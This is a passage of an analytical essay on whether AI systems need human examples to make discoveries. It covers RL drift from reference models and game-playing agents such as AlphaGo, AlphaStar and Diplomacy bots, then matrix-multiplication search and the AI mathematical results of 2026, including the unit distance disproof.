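| 14 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 13.8 |

No round moves the model more than about 0.12 nats from the previous round's model. Someone who checked only the latest round would see little change, yet over all the rounds the idea's probability rises from one in a million to near certainty. The same arithmetic applies to a trick that the checker wrongly accepts.

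Training can reward an idea only after the model has produced it, a difficulty the illustration leaves out. Real training starts with easier problems or partial successes, which make certain methods more common until they begin to work on harder problems. In Shi and colleagues' design, the reference also moves during training, because the teacher is a running average of the student's past versions.

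A fixed anchor also has to be strong enough to limit training. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with β = 0.001. With a reward of 1, this lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by up to e^1000, which is practically no limit. The penalty did not preserve breadth, and pass@128 was much lower with it than without it.

Distance from the original model is also a poor measure of originality. If a base model gives an answer 1% of the time and training makes it the only answer, the model has moved 4.6 nats without producing anything new. The falling pass@256 scores suggest that much of the drift in these experiments came from concentrating on existing answers in this way. Drift is more worrying for safety when it raises the probability of plans that the original model would almost never have proposed, and a single divergence figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of drift.

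### Prior, checker or budget

These experiments give no evidence that training on human data puts any solution permanently out of reach. They mostly show how much a solution costs to find, which depends on the checker as much as on the prior. At a cent per draw, finding the proof with five unusual moves costs about $5 if a reliable guide can score each move and $100 million if only the finished proof can be scored. If every complete attempt instead needed a $10,000 laboratory test, the search would cost $100 trillion. With a good guide, the prior hardly matters, and the limit is what the developer can spend. When only the final result can be scored, an idea with a low probability under the prior can cost more to find than any developer could spend.

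The dispute over pass@k covers only a small part of this range. It concerns models of at most 32 billion parameters and problems whose answers people already know. A thousand attempts also can't reliably detect solutions much rarer than one in a thousand, and a breakthrough might be a million times rarer than that. The results are good evidence that ordinary RLVR, as developers have applied it to small models, mostly makes known kinds of solution more reliable. They are much weaker evidence about long training with partial rewards, which could make a model's proposals very unlike those it learned from people.

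## Systems built with and without human examples

If human examples hold a search back, removing them should help. Researchers have tried this in several games and a few technical fields, nearly always on problems that a computer can score with little computation. The systems without human examples sometimes did better and sometimes far worse than those with them.

### How a human-trained network led to move 37

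In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles in Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went strongly against human tradition, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Envisioning's *move 37*, AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games and proposed moves to the search, estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Google DeepMind reports that Lee said the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

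AlphaGo found the move because its search tried moves other than the policy network's first choices. The search estimates how good each legal move is, adds a bonus, and explores the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move, divided by one more than the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good, but the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.0001. Their bonuses become equal once the search has tried the likelier move 4,999 times and the other not at all. A later version of AlphaGo ran 1,600 of these trials in about 0.4 seconds, so at that speed the search would try the unlikely move after little more than a second.

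From then on, the move's estimated value matters more than its prior probability. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, points out that the value of move 37 must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. Part of that estimate came from a second network, which DeepMind had trained on games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo thus assessed human-like proposals using an evaluator that did not depend on human opinions of good play.

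A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less remote than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a program choosing among them at random would have played move 37 about 30 times as often as the network predicted a person would. Human habit made this move less likely than chance, but it was a good guide for most moves. The AlphaGo team found that the network trained only to imitate people was better at proposing moves than a stronger network they had improved by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

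Move 37 is good evidence that a search with a human-like prior can find ideas that people would almost never propose, if it can evaluate thousands of candidates. It gives no reason to think that the prior had to be removed.

### Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. The system started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

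The 100–0 result is a poor measure of how much human data limited AlphaGo, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately. One added over 600 Elo points, and another added around 600 more. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves in a database of human games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves. The comparison shows that self-play produced a stronger player than imitation, but it did not test whether self-play works better without imitation beforehand.

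The closest test of that is AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and architecture but started from human games and hand-designed features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, won by 89 games to 11. Zero's rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Human data may have made Master weaker, although the hand-designed features could also explain the gap. But Master had already beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not kept it near the human level.

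AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what Go players already knew, in only a few days of computing. Silver and colleagues list five standard corner sequences from professional play that appeared in its training games. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that is also common among professionals. Later it played a previously unknown variation more often. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

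The cost of training without human games has since fallen. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero without using human games or search during training. It reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors. Developers no longer need human examples or a large budget to get strong play in a two-player game with exact rules.

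### StarCraft II, where starting from nothing failed

DeepMind got nearly the opposite result in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Its AlphaStar system had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then played against a league of other versions of itself, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% after imitation alone.

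They also measured how much each use of human data contributed, in a simplified setup with one map, one match-up and at most ten billion training steps.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

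On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's easiest built-in opponent, which is meant for beginners, scores 418. The agent without human data was therefore much weaker than that opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with an example. Suppose an agent has learned to fight reasonably well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft. It would have to carry out a long, precise series of actions by accident to discover that aircraft are worth building. People have already worked out how to use aircraft, so an agent can see the whole series in their games.

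The drift penalty, the more surprising entry in the table, raised the StarCraft system's rating by 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. It probably helped by preserving strategies that self-play would have dropped before the system learned to use them. This result counts against the argument that competition will loosen the anchor, because that argument assumes anchoring makes a system weaker.

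Ten billion steps is a limited amount of training, and an agent without human data might have improved with more. Developers can also supply human knowledge through rewards. OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a team battle game, learned without human games, but experts had carefully designed intermediate rewards for it. Those rewards provided some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from human examples.

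### Diplomacy and the need for partners

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Nobody can get far alone, because a unit usually needs another unit's support to take a territory, and that support can come from another player. All players reveal their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. They began with a two-player variant in which a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions per turn. DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck, so the large number of possible actions did not by itself make human examples necessary.

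DORA had no human prior, but its success depended on a prior that favoured actions close to its own best ones, rather than on broad exploration. In one example position, only two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a crucial French unit, and a random choice would hit one of them about once in a million tries. When DORA tested extra actions chosen uniformly at random during training, its rating rose only from 927 to 956. When the extra actions were small changes to ones that already scored well, its rating reached 1,023.

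DORA did much worse in the full game. In tests with one agent against six copies of another, an agent as strong as its opponents would score about 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, and SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random training seed also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when outnumbered.

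These results follow from a difference between purely competitive games and games in which players need one another. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can converge on that strategy, which then works against people as well as against copies of the agent. There is no such guarantee when players need one another. Suppose two allies will win a territory if both attack from the north or both from the south, but not if they split up. An agent that has learned the convention of going north with its copies will fail with people who always go south, and more practice with its copies won't help. If there were ten equally good conventions, an agent that settled on one at random would match its human allies one time in ten.

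Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore reintroduced human data. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans with a penalty for departing from the play of a network that imitates people. In 200 games with 62 human players, they tested two versions of Diplodocus, as well as DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned to respond to the imitating network. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

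| Player | Rank among the 43 with at least five games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

The margins are standard errors, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors and probably real. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

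Starting from human data was not enough to score well. Against a mixed population of agents, one that first learned to imitate humans and then trained through unconstrained self-play scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which stayed close to human play throughout training, scored 28% and 29%.

Yet Diplodocus's own choices were only loosely anchored. Its planning allowed for players with penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 0.1, and after the first turn it chose its own actions at 0.0001. At that strength, improving the expected score by one percentage point can multiply an action's odds by up to e^100, compared with about 1.1 at a strength of 0.1. Diplodocus used the human data mostly to predict what other players would do, then chose its best response from up to 30 likely actions. Similarly, an AI company planning a product launch or a negotiation could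 use an unusual strategy, but it would still need a good model of how people respond.

DORA was also exploitable in the two-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit it, and this opponent won about 90% of its games. DORA could beat the best human players but still badly misjudge positions it had not reached in games against people or copies of itself.

### Three ways to multiply matrices

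Matrix multiplication is a comparison case with no opponents or partners. The school method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. Two 4 by 4 matrices can be multiplied by dividing each into four 2 by 2 blocks, then using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Mathematicians have searched for better schemes ever since, and a computer can check any proposed scheme exactly.

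AlphaTensor, the DeepMind system described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), treated the search for algorithms as a game for one player. A table of numbers describes the multiplication, each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. For most interesting sizes, the player has more than 10^12 possible moves. The researchers gave AlphaTensor no human schemes to imitate. It learned from its own games and from artificial puzzles, which the researchers made by adding up random products so that they knew the answer in advance.

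AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it cut the count for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 schemes for the 4 by 4 case that use 49 multiplications and do not come from applying Strassen's method twice. People had known of no such schemes, so they had evidently explored only a small part of what was possible.

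A much simpler method soon overtook some of these results. Kauers and Moosbauer introduced it in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). Each product in a scheme has three parts: u and v, which select entries of the two matrices, and w, which determines where the result goes. If two products have the same u, then

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w).

Replacing the left side with the right is called a flip. It alters two products but not the total number of products or the final answer. A program makes random flips until two products share two of their three parts. It can then merge them, which saves a multiplication. Because every flip preserves correctness, the program spends no time on invalid schemes and needs no learned judgement.

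For 5 by 5 matrices, the first flip-graph search reached 95 multiplications when it started from AlphaTensor's scheme but only 97 when it started from the school method. This suggested AlphaTensor had found a region that random flips could not reach. Within about a year, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a move that temporarily makes a scheme longer, which lets the search escape dead ends. With this move, the search no longer needed to start from AlphaTensor's scheme. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) reports a scheme with 94 multiplications, found from the school method on a single processor thread.

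Flip graph searches have continued to produce records. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) attributes further improvements for 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 matrices to a version that considers only symmetrical schemes. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, Perminov (2026) reduced the best known number of multiplications for 79 matrix sizes, using software that runs on anything from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server. One of his schemes multiplies a 4 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 10 matrix with 115 multiplications, compared with 160 for the school method. Newer versions also convert schemes from one size to another. The search in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) can start from school methods or from the best schemes in the literature, whether people or programs found them.

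AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, used a language model. Its white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes improved matrix multiplication schemes for 14 matrix sizes, including one that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's scheme for 4 by 4 matrices uses 47, but it works only modulo 2.

The language model proposed changes to a computer program that searches for the multiplication schemes, and an automatic test kept the changes that helped. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that it gave AlphaEvolve a minimal program skeleton, and that the model redesigned the optimizer, starting values and error measure in 15 successive changes. The finished program, not the language model, then found the schemes by numerical optimization.

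This complicates the question of whether breakthroughs need proposals unlike those humans make. A model trained on human code wrote a program that an optimization specialist might recognize, and the program produced a scheme that nobody had found in 56 years. The model's human-like prior only had to make the program likely, not the scheme itself. A model that is very unlikely to write out an idea directly may therefore reach it easily by writing a short program that finds it.

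People then improved on this result too. In 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 4 by 4 scheme that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers (cited in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*, 2025). Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem, and warns that more computing power might solve it without any mathematical insight.

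None of these schemes has transformative novelty. Using a 48-multiplication scheme instead of Strassen's at every level, down to single numbers, would save about 12% of the multiplications for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The three methods also share a good deal of human thinking. All of them rely on Strassen's insight that fewer multiplications are possible and on mathematicians' way of writing schemes down, but AlphaTensor and the flip graphs did not use human examples of good schemes.

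### Detectors and proofs

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny changes in distance by sending laser light along arms several kilometres long. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a computer search for better designs. They described a very general detector as a grid of lasers, mirrors and other standard optical parts, and let a program adjust all the parts' properties together. The program started from many random settings and used a physics simulator to see which adjustments improved the detector's sensitivity.

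The search produced dozens of designs that, in simulation, outperform the best planned detector of this type. For some kinds of signal, the best design could observe up to 50 times the volume of space, or about 3.7 times as far. The program learned nothing from existing designs, and some of its own were very hard to understand. Adhikari has said his team needed months to work out why one was effective. That design seemed to use a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

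This fits the middle view well, because every part was familiar and at least one principle was old, but experts would hardly have proposed the arrangements. However, nobody has built any of these detectors. A simulator may leave out something that matters in a real instrument, and a search this thorough is good at finding designs that benefit from the omission. Krenn and his colleagues also didn't compare their system with one trained on human designs, so we can't tell from their result whether such a system would have done worse.

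AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, learned partly from human examples and partly from practice. DeepMind started with a language model trained on code and mathematics, trained it on human proofs in Lean, and then had it practise on about 80 million formal statements that another model had translated from problems written by people. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It spent days practising on variations of each problem it solved.

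AlphaProof practiced mostly on its own proofs, so it can count as a system that learned from experience. But people supplied the first proofs, the source of the problems and the library of earlier results it could cite. Nobody has trained a comparable prover from random symbols, so we can't tell how much each contributed. General-purpose language models have since gone further in mathematics, and they depend even more heavily on human text.

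### What the outcome depended on

| Case | How the system scores a candidate | Options at each step | Must people cooperate? | Result without human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Plays the game out | Hundreds | No | Stronger than with them |
| StarCraft II | Plays the game out over thousands of actions | About 10^26 | No | Far weaker |
| Diplomacy, two players | Plays the game out | Over 10^20 | No | Beat top human players |
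| Diplomacy, seven players | Plays the game out, but the result depends on the other players' habits | Over 10^20 | Yes | Slightly below average among people |
| Matrix multiplication | Exact algebra | Over 10^12 | No | Many records |
| Detector design | Physics simulator | Continuous settings | No | Better designs in simulation |

Every success in the last column had a cheap way to evaluate its attempts. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. If each game had been a laboratory test costing $10,000, training would have cost $290 billion. Where tests are that expensive, a developer would have to start from what people already know, even if starting from nothing might work better in the long run.

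Whether a system needs human examples seems to depend more on whether it can improve in small steps than on how many options it has. Two-player Diplomacy has far more options per turn than Go, yet DORA mastered it without human data. DORA could change one or two orders in a good action and see at once whether the change helped. Similarly, a flip always leads from one valid scheme to another. In StarCraft, an agent that starts to build aircraft gets worse for a long time before it gets better, and human examples got AlphaStar past that stage.

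When a system needs human partners, the right answer depends on the conventions those partners use. In seven-player Diplomacy, no amount of extra search alone would have helped DORA, because nothing in its training showed what those conventions are.

Many of the advances that would matter most to a company or a state combine the conditions in which human examples helped. Testing a new drug or an industrial strategy is expensive, the early steps often look like failures, and other people have to go along with the plan. Chip layouts, algorithms and formal proofs are more like Go. However, there are few cases to compare, and most come from DeepMind or Meta, which chose problems they had some hope of solving. A laboratory that tried and failed to train a system from scratch would probably not have published the result, so the published cases may overstate how well systems do without human examples.

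### When people learn the machine's moves

The move that AlphaGo's network rated at 1 in 10,000 in 2016 would probably get a higher rating from a network trained on today's professional games. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths studied this kind of change by comparing 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman Go program would have played.

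Go players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Players had become more willing to depart from traditional moves, and were not just repeating memorized ones like AlphaGo's move 37.

The measure of quality somewhat favours this conclusion, because a player who copies a strong program will score well when another strong program evaluates the moves. Part of the improvement may therefore be imitation. But imitation also changes what humans play. Once enough professionals play a machine's move, it appears in the records used to train the next network, and its probability under a human-like prior rises.

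A human-like prior therefore changes as its training data is updated. Language models trained in 2026 are trained on text about AlphaGo's openings and AlphaTensor's schemes, and they can propose variations on both as readily as on older human ideas. Search could gradually move far from the ideas of 2016 this way while staying close to the ideas of its own time. The people who judge proposals also learn, and a commentator who once thought move 37 was a mistake would now be much less likely to reject a similar move. This process works only for discoveries that people can understand well enough to use, and it takes time, so a developer in a hurry might not wait for it.

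## What the AI mathematical discoveries of 2026 were made of

The three views also differ on whether AI's discoveries so far are recombinations. There was little to disagree about in February 2025, when the AI theorist Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important and had produced no novel insight in any area of science. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication schemes appeared three months later, and by the autumn of 2026 his claim was plainly out of date for mathematics. Mathematics is also a good field for tracing a discovery's origins, because the parts of a proof are visible and experts can often say where each came from.

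### Counting unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the same grid. Every point has eight others at distance √5, because 1² + 2² = 5 and the step can go in eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these distances into 1. The count doubles each time the squared distance gains a new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

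| Squared distance | Primes in it | Points at that distance from a given point | Pairs per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | 8 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | 16 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 | 32 |

Each doubling requires a larger increase in the grid's size than the last, because the next prime is larger and makes the steps longer. With the best choice of distance, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs that distance apart, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3).

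In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added program to search through proof strategies. The model found the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof, which its nine authors checked, and a reflection by each of them.

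### From a grid to number fields of growing degree

A grid point (a, b) can be written as the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. 5 is not prime among the Gaussian integers, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero. Each of Erdős's primes likewise splits into two factors, and a step can use either of them. So k primes give 2^k combinations, and each can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives the 4 × 2^k points in the table.

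Erdős added primes within one number system, while OpenAI's model kept the same primes and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into as many as 2f factors, which form f pairs and can supply 2^f combinations. At degree 200, that is 2^100 combinations without a larger prime.

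The proof then has to turn these numbers into points in a plane. Each number in the fields it uses has f different representations as such a point. The construction takes the numbers with a fixed denominator whose representations all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, and plots only one representation of each. The proof uses fields in which a number at distance 1 from zero in one representation is at distance 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point therefore moves the point by exactly 1 in every representation, so a point that was more than 1 from the region's edge stays inside.

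The number of points and the number of pairs both grow like a constant raised to the power f. If there were 1,000^f points and 1,100^f pairs, the number of pairs would be about n^1.014 however large f becomes, because log 1,100 divided by log 1,000 is about 1.014. That would be enough to disprove the conjecture.

### Why the proof needs class field towers

Only some combinations of factors correspond to numbers in the field. The combinations fall into classes, and the proof can use only ratios of combinations in the same class. The largest class contains at least the total number of combinations divided by the number of classes. If the number of classes grows too fast, this division cancels the whole gain. A quantity called the discriminant limits the number of classes and also determines how thinly the field's integers are spread. In many familiar sequences of fields, the discriminant grows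 faster than any constant raised to the power of the field's degree.

An infinite class field tower avoids this. It is an endless sequence of fields, each containing the one before, in which only a fixed list of primes can ramify (split with repeated factors). That keeps each field's discriminant below a constant raised to the power of its degree. Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that such towers exist by showing that a tower never ends if the group describing its symmetries has at most d²/4 relations, where d is its number of generators. In an example from Alon and colleagues, only 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 ramify in the tower, and the prime 101 has to split completely at every level. The group has five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 6.25.

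With that example, their short proof guarantees an exponent of only about 1 + 6.24 × 10^-38. According to OpenAI, Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since shown that the exponent can be 1.014. This has no practical use, since even for 10^100 points, n^1.014 is only about 25 times n. The result matters because the exponent stays above 1 as n grows.

### Which parts were new

Most of the proof's parts already existed, including Golod and Shafarevich's towers and the argument about classes, which Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. They needed it to produce only one suitable number, whereas the new proof needs a great many. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used class field towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions.

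According to Alon and colleagues, a new ingredient was letting the degree of the field grow without limit. Sawin explains why a number theorist had little reason to try this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one field and let the region of points grow, but this gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so there is no sign that a higher degree would help. The bound improves only when the region stays fixed and the degree grows. A search that improved a construction in small steps would have found no gains to guide it, like the StarCraft agent that never learned to build aircraft.

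Whether this counts as recombination depends on how finely the proof is divided into parts, as it did for general relativity. Described as number fields applied to unit distances, the proof joins two familiar subjects. Increasing the degree of the number field while keeping everything else fixed is a more specific idea, and it has proved reusable. OpenAI lists five later papers that built on the proof within months, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

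### Imagination, belief and patience

All nine mathematicians were impressed, but they disagree about what the discovery required. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as much time looking as they spent on the proof. Before the proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed to do: spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. If one in ten of those who looked at the problem met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would have met all four.

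Noga Alon writes that everybody working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But most of them were trying to prove the conjecture, which was false, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard the counterexample was to find. Timothy Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A closely related one had turned out to be true, and he expected this one to be true as well.

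Jacob Tsimerman's account is the best evidence against the idea that people lacked imagination. He had looked briefly for a counterexample using a family of fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found the prospect scary because the calculations are hard to control and such attempts often fail. He suggests that AI may be able to work for longer in "more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

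Daniel Litt suggests two reasons why everybody might have missed a fairly short solution to a famous problem. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor method, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. Both reasons apply here. Litt thinks such problems have been rare but suspects that many more will soon be found.

Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, calling the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious and concluding that current models can have original ideas. He also studied the model's reasoning and found that it mostly tried to build a counterexample, running quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics and becoming methodical once it reached the crucial one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI remarked that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new. Victor Wang's view is closer to Bubeck's. He notes that objects of increasing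 degree had already been decisive in several parts of number theory and had precedents in combinatorics.

To measure the disagreement, Gowers suggests defining a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Experts can always guess a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so he adjusts the measure to roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time they need to complete the proof once they have the hint. "Look for a counterexample" seems like a one-bit hint, but it was worth more because experts thought it so unlikely to help. Gowers stresses that he is speculating, but he guesses that the unit distance proof needs rather few bits. He thinks Guth and Katz's proof of the related conjecture needed considerably more, because it used several surprising ideas.

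Belief and patience seem to have been larger obstacles to solving this problem than imagination. That supports the middle view, since the parts were familiar but researchers were unlikely to think of combining them. It doesn't show that a search needs an unusual prior, because a developer can ask a model to look for counterexamples, and its proposals can then be ones an algebraic number theorist would recognize.

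The model's success rate would be more informative than a single success. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot. If somebody had picked this problem in advance and run the model once, a success would show with 95% confidence that its chance of succeeding was above 5%. But people are discussing this problem because the model solved it, so the calculation doesn't apply. OpenAI later published a chart of its models' success rates on the problem with varying amounts of computing time. That removes the uncertainty about this problem, though not about the others in the collection.

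### Ten results for $2,000

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results by an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main result in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. The tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem, at the price of OpenAI's earlier model Sol. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also formalized each argument in Lean.

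Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. Several of the ten results are harder to dismiss as lucky finds, because their proofs have to cover every possible case. One proves new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another determines, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. The proofs may still consist of known techniques, but the list of results isn't enough to tell.

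A dispute followed over the attribution of the sphere-packing result and the construction of a non-sofic group. (A group is sofic, roughly, if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as desired, and whether every group is sofic had been a central open question.) OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that claiming human authorship for them would be misleading. A model can still write an entire proof whose main idea comes from someone else's work. Alon and colleagues traced the ideas behind the unit distance proof, but the announcement doesn't do this for either result. Wood noticed the same difficulty with the unit distance proof, where the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author who left that work out had not known about it, but a model has in some sense read all of it.

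Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, also from August, suggests roughly how many proposals such a discovery takes. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how an employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. It generated more than 600 initial ideas. If one of those led to the proof, the model's chance of proposing it was probably nearer one in a thousand than one in a billion, although the model then wrote millions of tokens to develop it. Somebody has since proved the same bounds by a different method, so there was more than one way to reach them.

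### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that a fluid can do so when a smooth external force acts on it. That covers two of the four versions in the official problem statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who refer to the problem mean the versions without a force.

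The unusual idea came from people. The dominant approach was to simulate a promising flow on a computer and then prove that the errors were small enough not to matter. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba worked without computers. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the total became infinite, but combining the layers could leave the force badly behaved. OpenAI's agents appear to have supplied the remaining step, which was to build such a layered solution with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

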